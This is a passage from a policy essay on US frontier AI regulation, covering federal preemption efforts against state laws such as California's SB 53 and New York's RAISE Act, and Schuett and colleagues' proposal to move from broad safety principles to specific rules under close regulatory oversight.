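As of early December 2026, Congress had not preempted the state frontier laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and New York and Illinois both completed their laws after Trump signed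 the order.

The federal government had put little in their place. According to the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*, a June 2026 executive order asked companies to let officials examine new models for 30 days before release, but companies could decline.

Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that any federal framework should preempt state law, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. This is a real concern if fifty states each define a frontier model differently, but it is weaker for the present laws, which share the same thresholds and most of the same duties. California and New York also let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule that state officials have approved. A company can therefore avoid some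 duplication without Congress removing anyone's right to sue.

The midterm elections made a purely deregulatory federal law less likely. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. Congress could learn from car safety law and say explicitly which state statutes its standard replaces and which lawsuits it still allows. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a loosely worded federal statute could remove California's reporting duties before any federal office was ready to receive the reports.

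### From principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues propose a way to regulate frontier AI before anyone knows what the detailed rules should be. They would start with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure. Regulators and independent experts would closely examine how each developer applied them. Meanwhile, the government would urgently hire people and build expertise. Over time, it would probably turn more of the principles into specific rules.

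Under this approach, a developer might have to show a regulator why its tests of a model's hacking ability were adequate. At first the regulator would judge the developer's own method. If several developers found that one test worked much better than the rest, the regulator could require it. Schuett and colleagues would vary the level of detail, so some requirements could be specific from the start. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, for example, needs no further research.

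Schuett and colleagues state the assumptions behind this. They think the risks are changing quickly and poorly understood, and that safety practices are still immature. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent better practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest, and that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's methods are adequate. Finally, they assume that frontier developers can cope with some legal uncertainty. They accept that more specific rules may be better if these assumptions are wrong.

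The assumption about regulators' judgement is the most doubtful. An official who cannot write a good test may also struggle to recognise a bad one, especially when the company has far more staff and computing power. The broad standard in the 1838 steamboat law failed because it lacked a reliable test and independent inspectors. The close oversight that Schuett and colleagues recommend could solve this problem, but only if the government pays for it and hires the right people. Detailed rules written in ignorance would be easier to enforce, but companies could satisfy them without making their models much safer.

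The state laws have adopted only part of the plan. They make developers disclose information that a regulator would need, and Illinois will require outside auditors. But they do not require a model to be safe or assign an official to judge whether a company's framework is good enough. New York's office comes closest to what Schuett and colleagues want, because it has its own funding and must recommend changes to the law. A legislature could add a duty of reasonable care that the office could enforce before an accident, then let the office write specific rules for the dangers it had learned to measure.
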